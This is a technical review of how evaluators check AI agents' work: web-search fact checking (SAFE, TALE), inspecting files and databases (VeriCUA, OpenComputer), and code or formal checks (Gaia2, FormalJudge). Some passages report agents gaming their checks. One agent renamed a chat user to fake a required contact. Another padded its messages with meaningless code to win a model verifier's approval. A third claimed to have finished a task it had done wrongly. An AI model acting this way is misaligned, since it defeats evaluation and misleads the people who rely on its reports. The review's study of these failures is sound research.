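In EvoMAS, after the last check, the same model that did the research writes the reward. The prompt doesn't require it to cite a source for its conclusion, and it could misread a page even if it found the right one.

SAURON separates gathering evidence from checking it. An investigator gathers evidence and submits each claim with a type and a precise location, such as the field that stores the savings goal. Another component retrieves the content at that location. If the claim is exact, for example that the goal is $20,000, software compares the two values. If the claim needs interpretation, a model call assesses it using only the claim and the cited passage, not the investigator's reasoning. SAURON rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve and returns the reason to the investigator. A further component accepts the investigator's verdict on a criterion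 only if the verified claims support it.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another evaluator for agents that operate computers and phones, uses written rules to make the final decision. It first looks around the environment and lists requirements, some of them mandatory. It then marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. The work succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet.

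The rules also limit what each kind of evidence can establish. A file's contents, a database record or a screenshot taken after the action can show that a requirement is met. The agent's statement that it has finished can help the evaluator decide where to look but cannot count as proof. This removes one of the main causes of false acceptance among text-only judges. The evaluator marks a requirement unmet only when separate checks refute it, so one failed lookup cannot cause it to reject correct work. Because the rules are fixed, the same findings always produce the same verdict.

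### When to stop

An evaluator can reject a subtask after finding one violated requirement, but it has to confirm every requirement before accepting. The most efficient check is therefore often a search for a counterexample. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a different system with the same name, describes a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison, which went on without reaching a verdict. An evaluator trained to choose its checks looked for a slide without notes, found one and stopped.

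That evaluator consists of a judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a separate model that carries out the checks on the live machine. Wang and colleagues trained only the judge. They rewarded it most for a correct verdict reached without any checks and somewhat less for one reached after checking. They penalized a wrong verdict more heavily if the judge had not checked anything, and gave the largest penalty for failing to reach a verdict.

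They then compared its verdicts with those of test scripts on three benchmarks. Without this training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the scripts in 68% to 70% of cases on average. Adding worked examples to the larger models' prompts changed this by about one percentage point at most. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 74%, and its checks used roughly half as many tokens as those of GPT-5.4 with examples. Its advantage over the untrained version ranged from 8.3 points on desktop tasks to 1.3 on web tasks.

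Every evaluator also needs a rule for cases that remain unsettled when it stops.

| Evaluator | Stops when | If the evidence is still insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| EvoMAS, Xu and colleagues | The model submits its verdict | The reward must still be 0 or 1 |
| SAURON, Sanayei and colleagues | It has decided every criterion or used up its budget | Undecided criteria count as unmet |
| VAGEN, Cui and colleagues | The evidence settles the matter, or the third stage ends | It gives a verdict with low, medium or high confidence |
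| VeriCUA, Sun and colleagues, on a live machine | It has settled the mandatory requirements or used up its budget | It abstains |
| VeriCUA, Sun and colleagues, from a recording | It has completed its passes through the recording | It uses a verdict from a single reading before the checks |
| VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues | It reaches a verdict or has used two rounds of checks | It returns "uncertain", which earns the agent no reward |

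Counting undecided criteria as unmet lowers the risk of false acceptance but rejects some correct work. The evaluator can instead abstain, which avoids a forced guess. On a live machine, VeriCUA (Sun et al.) reached a verdict on 82% of phone tasks and 78% of desktop tasks, and those verdicts were right 95.1% and 88.7% of the time, respectively. Designers who allow abstention have to decide how to handle the remaining fifth or so of tasks, for example whether to ask a person.

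The EvoMAS prompt has no rule for a claim that the evaluator can neither confirm nor refute. If the evaluator gives such a claim 0, the planner has to read the feedback to tell whether the claim was wrong or couldn't be checked.

### What the EvoMAS experiments measured

Xu and colleagues kept the agents fixed and compared results with the planner, evaluator and updater switched on and off. Success rates were higher with them on for both GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult academic questions. For GAIA, they used a chain of three agents built on GPT-4.1, in which one answered from its own knowledge, one searched the web and one combined the answers. The gains on GAIA tended to be larger for harder tasks. For HLE, they used a chain that generated several answers and then selected one, and tested it separately with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

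The experiment switches all three components on or off together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator or its tools. The improvement could have come from splitting the question into parts or from keeping a record of earlier results. A second experiment has the same limitation because it replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o in the planner, the evaluator and the agents all at once. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 77.8% on GAIA's easiest level and from 14.2% to 21.4% on the next level.

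The test sets are also very small. HLE and DeepResearcher (a set of research questions) each contributed 10 tasks. In the main comparison, the full EvoMAS system scored 60% on HLE and the best competing systems scored 50%, a difference of one question. On DeepResearcher the scores were 90% and 60%, a difference of three questions. The GAIA scores are consistent with 9 tasks at the easiest level and 14 at the next. If those counts are right, the gain from switching to GPT-4o was two tasks at the easiest level and one at the next.

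To measure the value of the tools, researchers would have to remove only the evaluator's web search and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own evaluator. When it could read files and databases through code as well as inspect the screen, it reached a verdict more often without accepting more failed work.

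## How does an evaluator check claims by searching the web?

To judge a research subtask, an evaluator often needs facts from web pages that the agent did not provide. An evaluator with a search tool splits the agent's answer into claims, writes queries, opens some of the results and compares each claim with what it finds. It then searches again or combines its findings into one verdict.

### Splitting the answer into claims

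Much of this procedure comes from SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 to check long answers containing many facts. SAFE separates an answer into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops those irrelevant to the question, and searches for evidence on the rest. If an agent wrote "It cost $200 million and earned over $1 billion" about a film, SAFE would produce two facts and replace "it" with the film's title, because a search without the title would be unlikely to find relevant evidence.

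Checking every fact separately takes many steps. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls for a single fact: two model calls to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write queries, five searches, and one model call for the verdict.

Splitting text into separate facts can also introduce errors, for example when a fact loses a condition stated earlier. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps each sentence whole, and its evaluator reads the entire report to work out what the sentence means. If the evidence contradicts or is inconclusive about any part of a sentence, the whole sentence fails.

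According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE combines its findings into an overall factuality score. A pipeline needs a different rule, because an answer with nine correct facts and the wrong film title should fail, not score 90%. The evaluator has to use the subtask's completion test to identify which claims must be correct for the answer to pass.

### TALE's search loop

TALE (Tool-Augmented LLM Evaluation) checks short answers to factual questions, which makes it closer to the evaluator of a typical research subtask. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *TALE*, give the algorithm. In slightly changed notation, x is the question and c is the answer under evaluation:

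1. Write a first query from the question alone: q₁ = Q(x).
2. Search, keep the top three results and summarise them: Eᵢ = Σ(S(qᵢ)).
3. Compare the summary with the answer: Rᵢ = R(x, c, Eᵢ). These notes record whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and what is still missing.
4. Add the query, summary and notes to a memory M, write a better query from it, qᵢ₊₁ = Q′(M), and return to step 2.
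5. After N rounds (three by default), give a verdict and an explanation: (v, r) = J(x, c, E, R), where E and R contain all the summaries and notes.

The first query leaves out the agent's answer so that the search doesn't start from the assumption that the answer is correct. The number of search rounds is fixed, whereas the evaluator in *DeepFact* searches until it judges the evidence sufficient or uses up its budget.

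In one of Badshah and colleagues' examples, TALE checks an answer to the question of which tennis player was born first, Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart. The answer given is Stewart, with 1957 as his birth year and 1966 as Frana's. TALE's first search confirms Frana's year but finds nothing about Stewart, so it searches again and finds that Stewart was born in 1946. TALE accepts the answer because Stewart is still older, and points out the wrong year in its explanation. That explanation would matter if a later subtask used Stewart's birth year.

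### What searching added in TALE's experiments

Badshah and colleagues tested TALE on 300 questions from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. Three people who had the reference answers marked each response as correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared the evaluators with the majority of the three. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

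κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers evaluated in the table. It was also the only evaluator in every row except the third, where it voted with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
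| One verdict, no search | 0.381 | 0.375 |
| Majority of ten verdicts, no search | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Majority of three models, no search | 0.609 | 0.527 |
| One search | 0.658 | 0.583 |
| TALE, three rounds | 0.914 | 0.701 |

Voting helped even though it added no evidence, so some of the single verdicts must have been wrong for reasons other than missing facts. A single search helped more than either vote. TALE improved the results further, but the cause is harder to identify because TALE adds summaries and notes as well as extra searches.

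Searching mainly made the evaluator accept fewer answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 79% of its own answers on AmbigQA and 77% on HotpotQA without tools, but 59% and 48% with TALE.

The kappa of 0.914 is TALE's best result. Across nine pairings of evaluator and answering model, its kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 on AmbigQA and from 0.41 to 0.70 on HotpotQA. TALE did better than the same evaluator without tools in every pairing on both datasets. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably know more of the answers without searching, so the gain from using tools on these questions may now be smaller.

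The evaluator also did worse when the researchers searched for the question itself instead of letting the model write queries. Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers) fell from 0.957 to 0.844 on AmbigQA and from 0.850 to 0.823 on HotpotQA. A fourth round of searching made the verdicts worse, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to redundant and irrelevant material. Three rounds took 27 seconds and cost about a fifth of a cent per answer.

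### A release date checked page by page

TALE reads the short extracts that a search engine returns. An evaluator can also open the pages the agent cited, and *AJ-Bench* includes a full record of one doing so. In that example, the user asked for three films that premiered in 2024 and opened in cinemas on the same day in mainland China and the United States, with links to credible sources. The agent listed *The Beekeeper* first and gave January 12, 2024 as its release date in both countries.

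The evaluator found the criterion that applied to this film and confirmed that the agent's answer named it. It then opened three of the cited pages:

1. The first was a page on Box Office Mojo, a website of cinema earnings. The agent had cited it for the US date, but the evaluator noted that it confirmed the Chinese one.
2. The film's Wikipedia page confirmed the US date.
3. Another Box Office Mojo page listed January 12 for both countries.

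The evaluator accepted the film. Either the agent or the evaluator probably misdescribed the first page, but the verdict doesn't depend on that page because the third page lists both dates. A more serious limitation is that the evaluator had only one independent source for the Chinese date, since the two Box Office Mojo pages come from the same website.

A text-only judge would have received the same answer and list of links. It could have seen that the text and the agent's summary table gave the same date, and it might have remembered the US release date from its training. It could also have noticed weak evidence elsewhere in the answer, where the agent cited a YouTube video and a Reddit post for the Chinese release of *Deadpool & Wolverine*. But it could not have known whether the links worked or which dates the pages listed. The *AJ-Bench* prompt for text-only judges lets them consider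 whether a link looks plausible, but an invented link can also look plausible.

Opening pages helped across the benchmark's multi-step search tasks, where tools raised DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 0.63 to 0.82.

### Where tools helped and where they did not

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues from Apple and the University of Cambridge tested tools for judging which of two responses is better. Their system first chooses the tools that suit the responses. It can check facts with a version of SAFE, run code, or use code to check mathematics. If no tool seems useful, it returns the verdict of an ordinary text-only judge.

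The table shows how often the judges chose the correct response. With the "simple prompt", the text-only judge was asked just to select the better text. The "detailed prompt" is ArenaHard, a widely used set of instructions that also has the judge write its own answer for comparison.

| Kind of response | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
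| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition-level code, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Hard school maths | Varied with the prompt | About 56%, below the detailed prompt without tools |
| Simple code | Above 97% for GPT-4-class models | Up to 9 points lower |
| General chat and safety | Varied with the judge | At most about 2 points lower |

Tools also improved results on short factual answers and simple maths. Findeis and colleagues conclude that external tools help in many but not all cases.

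In the first two rows, changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on long factual answers from 63% to 78% without any search. Search then added only two more points. A developer who compared a search tool with a poorly prompted judge would therefore greatly overestimate the tool's value.

The large gain on code may also depend on who wrote the solutions. People wrote the correct ones and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. Judges without tools did worse than chance, possibly because they preferred GPT-4's style. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing that preference, which would be weaker if one model had written both solutions.

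The researchers examined 30 of their system's errors. In 9, the system chose the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was the one that refused for safety reasons. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

### SAFE and its successors in 2026

More recent studies have compared search-based checkers with strong models that don't search. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested both on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers in which people had labelled 6,954 claims as supported or unsupported. SAFE and FIRE used GPT-4.1, while VeriFastScore uses a smaller model trained to check claims. EAVer, the researchers' own system, uses a trained model with 8 billion parameters. The search counts are averages over this set and a second one.

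| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 0.72 | 42% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.62 | 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 0.69 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 0.65 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 0.74 | 36% |

SAFE searched more than any other system but had a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 without search. The comparison isn't exact, because each system splits the answers differently and the researchers scored only claims that matched a labelled one. On the second set, SAFE did slightly better than GPT-4.1 without search. Even so, many searches do not guarantee good verdicts.

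EAVer needs few searches because it groups claims about the same person or event and reuses what it has found. It also rates its confidence in each claim and searches the web for a group's claims only if it is unsure about at least one of them. Without this rule, it made nearly twice as many searches on FaStFact-Bench, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72.

The confidence ratings were only partly reliable. On the second set, EAVer correctly judged 85% of the claims it rated high confidence, 67% of those it rated medium and 80% of those it rated low. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims seem familiar and lead to broad queries, while low-confidence claims often contain rare names that are easier to search for.

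The type of claim affects which errors a checker makes. Huang and colleagues tested systems on 621 sentences from research reports. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported sentences, and the published scores imply that it accepted only about a fifth of the unsupported ones. SAFE did nearly the reverse on FaStFact-Bench. Technical claims seldom appear word for word in a search extract, and SAFE often treats a claim as unsupported when its search fails. GPT-Researcher, a research agent used as a checker, rejected only 1% of the supported sentences but accepted roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones, because it counted a sentence as supported when it found pages on the same topic.

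Huang and colleagues' own evaluator first uses broad queries to find relevant documents. It then looks in each document for answers to specific questions about the details the claim depends on. With the same GPT-4.1 model, it rejected 12% of the supported sentences and accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported ones.

The reference labels for such claims are uncertain. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge of the subject correctly judged only 60.8% of the test sentences hidden among the others. After three rounds of reviewing evaluators' verdicts and evidence, their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

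### How web evidence misleads an evaluator

Using search results correctly is often harder than finding the right page. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied models that answer questions about changing facts. When a model gave a wrong answer, they reran it twice, first with only the correct pages and then with those pages mixed in with everything else the search had returned. If it succeeded the first time and failed the second, the other pages had misled it. The two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed mainly after finding the evidence, and misleading pages caused most of those failures.

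Evaluators have a weakness similar to that of these models, which were answering questions rather than evaluating answers. In *AJ-Bench*'s multi-step search tasks, about 94% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors came from misreading what a tool returned or reasoning badly about correct evidence. The rest came from failing to call a tool or calling the wrong one.

#### Outdated and copied pages

Hu, Singh and colleagues use the question of who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year to illustrate several kinds of misleading page. Before February 2024, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared the record with four wins each, and pages from that time are still online. Another page may correctly name Taylor Swift as the performer with the most wins, which answers a narrower question. An unreliable site may republish the old tie under a 2026 date or invent a new record holder.

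An evaluator that always trusts the newest page can handle the first case but not the others. In two earlier test sets, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct ones, so a model could do well just by choosing the newest. Results from such tests may overstate how well an evaluator would handle the open web.

Copying between websites also makes a claim look better supported than it is. TALE has no fixed measure of a source's credibility and relies partly on agreement between sources. If five websites have copied a film's budget from the same mistaken article, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the article alone. To detect this, the evaluator would have to trace where each site got the figure.

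#### Pages that mention a claim without supporting it

A page can contain the agent's answer and still not support it. One question in the TALE experiments was when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened "before redevelopment". The reference answer was 1978, but the agent answered 2022, the year the rebuilt hospital opened. TALE's first search found the 1978 date. Its second search found pages about the 2022 opening, and TALE accepted the wrong answer because the year matched.

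Zheng, Zheng and colleagues give a similar example about Einstein, who received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922. A page that mentions both years can easily seem to support the claim that he won the 1922 prize. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to compare the whole claim, including its dates and conditions, with the passage instead of looking for a matching name or number.

#### No evidence found

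A search can fail because the claim is false, because the query was poor, or because nobody has published the fact. In another TALE example, an agent answered that the actor Donnie Yen had won a wushu (martial arts) tournament several times. The search confirmed his role in the film named in the question but returned nothing about tournaments. TALE rejected the answer, although the human annotators had accepted it.

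TALE's instructions allow the model to rely on its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive, but the verdict must still be true or false. Under the stricter *AJ-Bench* instructions, any unverifiable claim counts as a failure, much as an undecided criterion does in SAURON.

More verdicts would let the evaluator distinguish claims it has refuted from claims it could not verify. *OpenFC* (2026) uses four: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. *LongSearchEval* (2026) treats a missing citation as the agent's error, but marks a claim as unverifiable if the only problem is that the evaluator cannot open the source. A pipeline could then ask the agent for another source when a claim is unverifiable and for a new answer when it is refuted.

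#### Pages that change

A correct verdict can become wrong when the facts change. Hu, Singh and colleagues checked the reference answers in their question sets and found that changing knowledge caused 86% of the annotation errors. In 76% of the errors, the answer had changed, and in another 10%, the source page no longer supported the answer.

Web pages change, so the agent and the evaluator may see different versions of a page even if neither makes a mistake. The prompt in *OpenFC* includes a cutoff date for evidence, which at least makes clear what date the verdict applies to. Saving a copy of each page would also let a person check later what the evaluator had read. *AJ-Bench* avoids the problem by leaving out questions on topics such as shopping prices and travel, so its results don't show how well evaluators handle pages that change quickly.

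#### The agent and the evaluator use the same wrong page

Opening the agent's citations is a good way to catch invented or misread sources, but it can't reveal errors in the sources themselves. *LongSearchEval* opens only the pages that the agent cited and runs no searches, so it measures whether the answer agrees with the agent's evidence. If the agent took a film's budget from a page with the wrong figure, this kind of evaluator would find the same figure there and accept it.

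An evaluator that runs its own search may find a better source, but it can also end up on the same page the agent used, especially if it writes similar queries and the search engine ranks that page first. Web pages may also contain text written to influence the evaluator's verdict.

According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark for research agents checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the reliability of the source. Therefore, there is little evidence on how often evaluators accept a claim that matches its source when the source is wrong.

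## When should the evaluator inspect files, query systems or run code?

Many subtasks end in a change on a machine, such as a saved spreadsheet, a new database record or a different setting. No web page describes that change, so searching can't confirm it, and the trajectory may not show it either. Sun and colleagues point out that an action log shows that the agent attempted an edit, but the edit may remain unsaved, or an operation may fail without a visible warning. The evaluator then has to examine the state of the environment.

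### A video task that only looked finished

In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, an agent had to record one video on an Android phone, but it recorded three and reported that it had finished. A model that saw the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did a checking program that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA queried the phone's media store, which lists its photos and videos, and found the extra clips. The test software had recorded the phone's storage before the agent started, so VeriCUA could compare the storage before and after the run. The checking program did not have that earlier record.

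Correct work can also look unfinished. In another run, the screenshot judge and the checking program both rejected a playback queue even though the app's database listed the items in the requested order.

An agent can change a system's state so that the requirement appears to be met. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) describes an agent in a simulated software firm that couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to that colleague's name. A check that looked only for a message to someone with the right name would pass this run. To catch this, the evaluator would have to compare the account's identifier with the colleague's or look for changes that nobody had requested.

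### Three ways to check the state

An evaluator can read screenshots and logs, query the system with tools it chooses, or run a fixed program written for the task. Sun and colleagues compared a version of each, all using Gemini 3 Flash. The screenshot judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. For the fixed program, the model wrote one script per task, with full access to the machine but without first exploring where the application kept its data. VeriCUA, the evaluator that chose its own tools, explored the machine before deciding what to check.

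The table covers 361 runs from OSWorld and 169 from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software. It counts VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections.

| Evaluator | OSWorld: false acceptance | OSWorld: false rejection | ScienceBoard: false acceptance | ScienceBoard: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge | 28% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Generated program | 26% | 22% | 22% | 28% |
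| VeriCUA | 14% | 29% | 5% | 40% |

The generated programs could read everything on the machine, but they accepted almost as much failed work as the screenshot judge did. Sun and colleagues explain that a script written without exploring the application can query the wrong location. VeriCUA accepted far less failed work, but it rejected more correct work, or left it undecided, than the programs did.

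Wang and colleagues give another example of why it matters to know where to look. Their evaluator had to confirm that an agent had disabled a setting called Presenter Console. The model operating the screen found the setting in two steps when the judge named both the setting and its menu. The same model gave up after nine steps when a different judge named only the setting.

An evaluator often can't tell from the screen alone whether a subtask is finished. On a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs using only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. The share of correct work it accepted rose from 58% to 88%.

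Exploration helps less when the evaluator has only a recording. On 1,019 recorded runs labelled by people, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single reading by the same model and 89.7% for a single reading by Claude Opus 4.8. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 70.4%, the single reading by the same model scored 57.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. A stronger model can make up for a less thorough search of a recording, but it can't read a file that the recording doesn't show.

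A judge's design matters too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a model judge that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Its false acceptance rate is close to zero, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two older judges. Giving the older judges the same underlying model as the new one improved them only modestly.

These results suggest that the evaluator should match its check to the requirement. If the requirement concerns stored data, the evaluator should read that data, as the judges in *AJ-Bench* can do with files, databases and office programs. If it concerns appearance, a screenshot may be better evidence than the file.

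### What OpenComputer's model judge missed

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed verifier with a model judge on 120 completed desktop tasks that people had also judged. The fixed verifier is a set of small programs for each application that read the application's saved files, databases or programming interfaces. The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the relevant steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more. Both used the same checklist for each task.

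The fixed verifier matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. On individual checklist items, the verifier agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. The gap is larger for whole tasks because one wrong item can change the verdict.

The judge missed some mistakes that were tiny on the screen. In one spreadsheet, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looked nearly right, but the workbook file showed what each cell contained. Other agents formatted the wrong selection or edited a field in a partly hidden panel. In terminal tasks, the decisive error message could have scrolled out of view, and a screenshot could not show that an output file was missing.

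The judge could not open the workbook or list the output files, so the comparison supports inspecting the state directly but doesn't show that programs judge better than models with the same access. The choice of tasks also favoured the programs, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that programs could not fully check. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a checking program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not detect whether it visibly connects the right two boxes.

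The programs also needed a lot of debugging. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' results with a model's judgment. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of these, even though the programs had already passed their own tests. An automated repair process fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 human-judged tasks, the programs' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after the repairs. The model judge matched people's judgments on 95 of the 120 tasks (79%), so more than half of the programs' final lead came from the repairs.

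### Exact checks and model judgment in Gaia2

The verifier in *Gaia2* uses code for exact comparisons and a model for free text. The tasks take place on a simulated phone with apps for messages, email, calendars and so on. For each task, human annotators write down the smallest set of state-changing actions that would complete it, such as sending a message or adding an event. The agent can search and read as much as it likes. The verifier then works as follows:

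1. It checks that the agent used each state-changing tool the expected number of times.
2. It matches each expected action with one of the agent's actions. Values such as the ID of an email must be identical, while a model decides whether the wording of a message is equivalent.
3. It checks that each action came after the actions it depends on. If the task sets a time, the action can be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

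The researchers compared this verifier with a baseline on the 450 labelled trajectories. In the baseline, one model received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt.

| Verifier | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Code and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
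| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

These scores imply that the model alone accepted about a third of the failed trajectories, while the same model combined with code accepted fewer than 1%. Both setups had the same criteria and record of actions, so missing evidence doesn't explain the errors the model made alone. Without code, the model had to make every comparison at once, whereas the combined verifier gave it only the questions that code couldn't settle.

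The model's part of the verifier could also be manipulated. When the researchers used an early version to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to put long passages of meaningless code in its messages, and the model accepted them. Adding a check on the messages' style stopped this.

### Turning requirements into formal conditions

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model for small questions and software for the rest. In its example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival if the trip includes a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15.

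FormalJudge splits the request into conditions and extracts the facts they need from the trajectory. It reads structured values such as prices directly and uses a model for facts that need interpretation. It then writes the conditions in Dafny, a language for stating properties that software can prove:

budget: 450 + 300 ≤ 800, which is true

dates: flight → (check-in ≥ arrival), which is false because March 15 is before March 16

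verdict: budget ∧ dates, which is false

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The Z3 solver determines whether the combined condition holds. The model doesn't have to weigh the acceptable price against the wrong date, and a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't affect the proof.

The table averages the published accuracies over seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. In the middle column, the judge could write and run Python scripts.

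| Benchmark | Model judge | Judge with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (user requirements) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The reference labels behind these figures are the majority verdicts of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which each judged every trajectory three times. The accuracies therefore measure agreement with a panel that includes the judge model, and they would not reveal an error that the panel shared.

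Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over Python to formal proof, which can cover every possible input. But a finished trajectory has only one set of dates and prices, which an ordinary script could compare just as reliably. Some of the gain may instead come from splitting the request into small facts.

A proof also doesn't establish that the facts are true. FormalJudge takes them from the trajectory, so if the trajectory wrongly records a file as saved, a valid proof can still lead to a wrong verdict. According to Zhou and colleagues, most of the remaining errors arise when the model splits up the request or extracts the facts. Their own example contains a mistake of this kind. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the condition only requires check-in to be no earlier than that day, so a later check-in on March 17 would pass.

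### How fixed checks fail

Someone has to write a fixed check for each task. Xu, Song and colleagues spent about 3,000 person-hours on 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task, including the time to prepare the data and the simulated company. That effort can be worthwhile for a subtask that a pipeline runs thousands of times. When a pipeline makes a new plan for each request, a model has to write the checks, and errors like those in the generated programs become more likely.

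A check can also rest on a wrong assumption about the software. In one OpenComputer task, an agent correctly tagged and rated three images in the photo program darktable. The verifier failed four of the ten checklist items because it looked for the tags in the wrong database. The query returned an error, which the verifier counted as proof that the tags did not exist. It should have treated the error as a lack of evidence, just as a web evaluator should when a search finds nothing.

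Other checks reject valid alternatives. *Gaia2* fails an agent that sends a message through the Messages app when the annotators used Chats, though its specific instructions are meant to prevent such cases. Because the verifier counts state-changing actions, it can also fail an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. This strictness makes sense for emails, which the agent can't take back, but it would reject good work in a pipeline that needs only a correct calendar.

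Even established benchmarks contain such errors. VeriCUA appeared to accept 28 failed runs on OSWorld, but Sun and colleagues found that in about 18 of them the benchmark's own checking program had wrongly marked a success as a failure. VeriCUA's real false acceptance rate there is therefore lower than the 14% in the table. VeriCUA's instructions are meant to prevent similar mistakes in the checks it writes. For instance, it shouldn't require a particular folder unless the user named one, and it should list a folder's contents instead of testing for a single filename.

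Developers can test a check before relying on it. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) describes phone tasks for which GPT-5.2 generated several end states. Some were correct, and others had a missing change, an extra change to unrelated data or a wrong value. The researchers kept a checking program only if it scored every end state as expected. Otherwise, they corrected the task by hand.

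For subtasks that produce software, the evaluator can run the program. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a separate verifier writes tests from the specification before it sees the code. It then reads the code and receives up to six altered versions that still pass its tests, so it can add tests to catch them. If the original program fails a test, the agent that wrote the program learns the input, the result and the violated requirement, but doesn't see the test's code. The agent can reject a complaint that contradicts the specification, which gives it some protection against a wrong test.

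### Checking without changing the work

An evaluator with access to the environment can damage the work it is checking. Sun and colleagues limit VeriCUA to a fixed list of commands that only read data, and they block arguments that could run other commands. Their software also computes a digest, a short fingerprint, of the relevant files and databases before and after the check to detect any changes. VeriCUA reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen.

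Giving each evaluator a restored copy also prevents its checks from changing what the next one sees. In the Android tests, the software saves a snapshot of the phone when the agent stops and can restore it in about fifteen seconds, so several evaluators can examine the same end state.

An evaluator can't always get an accurate copy of the agent's end state to inspect. Wang and colleagues tried to recreate end states by replaying the agent's actions, but a replay can end differently, and two end states with identical screenshots can contain different unsaved edits. For their tests, they kept only runs that had the same outcome in six replays. During training, they allowed one check per end state. They also told the model operating the screen to inspect the work without completing or repairing it, though a list of permitted commands would be a stronger safeguard than an instruction.

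Saving a file before checking it can also change the verdict, because an agent that forgot to save could still pass. OpenComputer's test software tries to save the agent's work in some applications before it runs the checks. If a pipeline did this on a copy, the evaluator would accept the saved copy, but the next agent would open the original file without the changes.

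## Can structured analysis make up for missing evidence?

If a text-only judge approves bad work, its developer can give it tools or make it reason more carefully about the text it already has. The second option is *structured analysis*, in which the judge works through a checklist, reviews the work step by step, audits its own first verdict, or compares several answers where they differ. EvoMAS's step-by-step analysis tool also counts as structured analysis because it adds no outside evidence.

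These methods can catch any error that is visible in the text. On the film subtask, a checklist would catch a missing budget, two conflicting earnings figures, or a division error. It wouldn't catch a wrong budget copied from a website, an example of what You and colleagues call the closed-world limit. A judge that has to guess may also reject good work, for example when the agent used a valid method that the judge doesn't recognize.

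### What checklists improve

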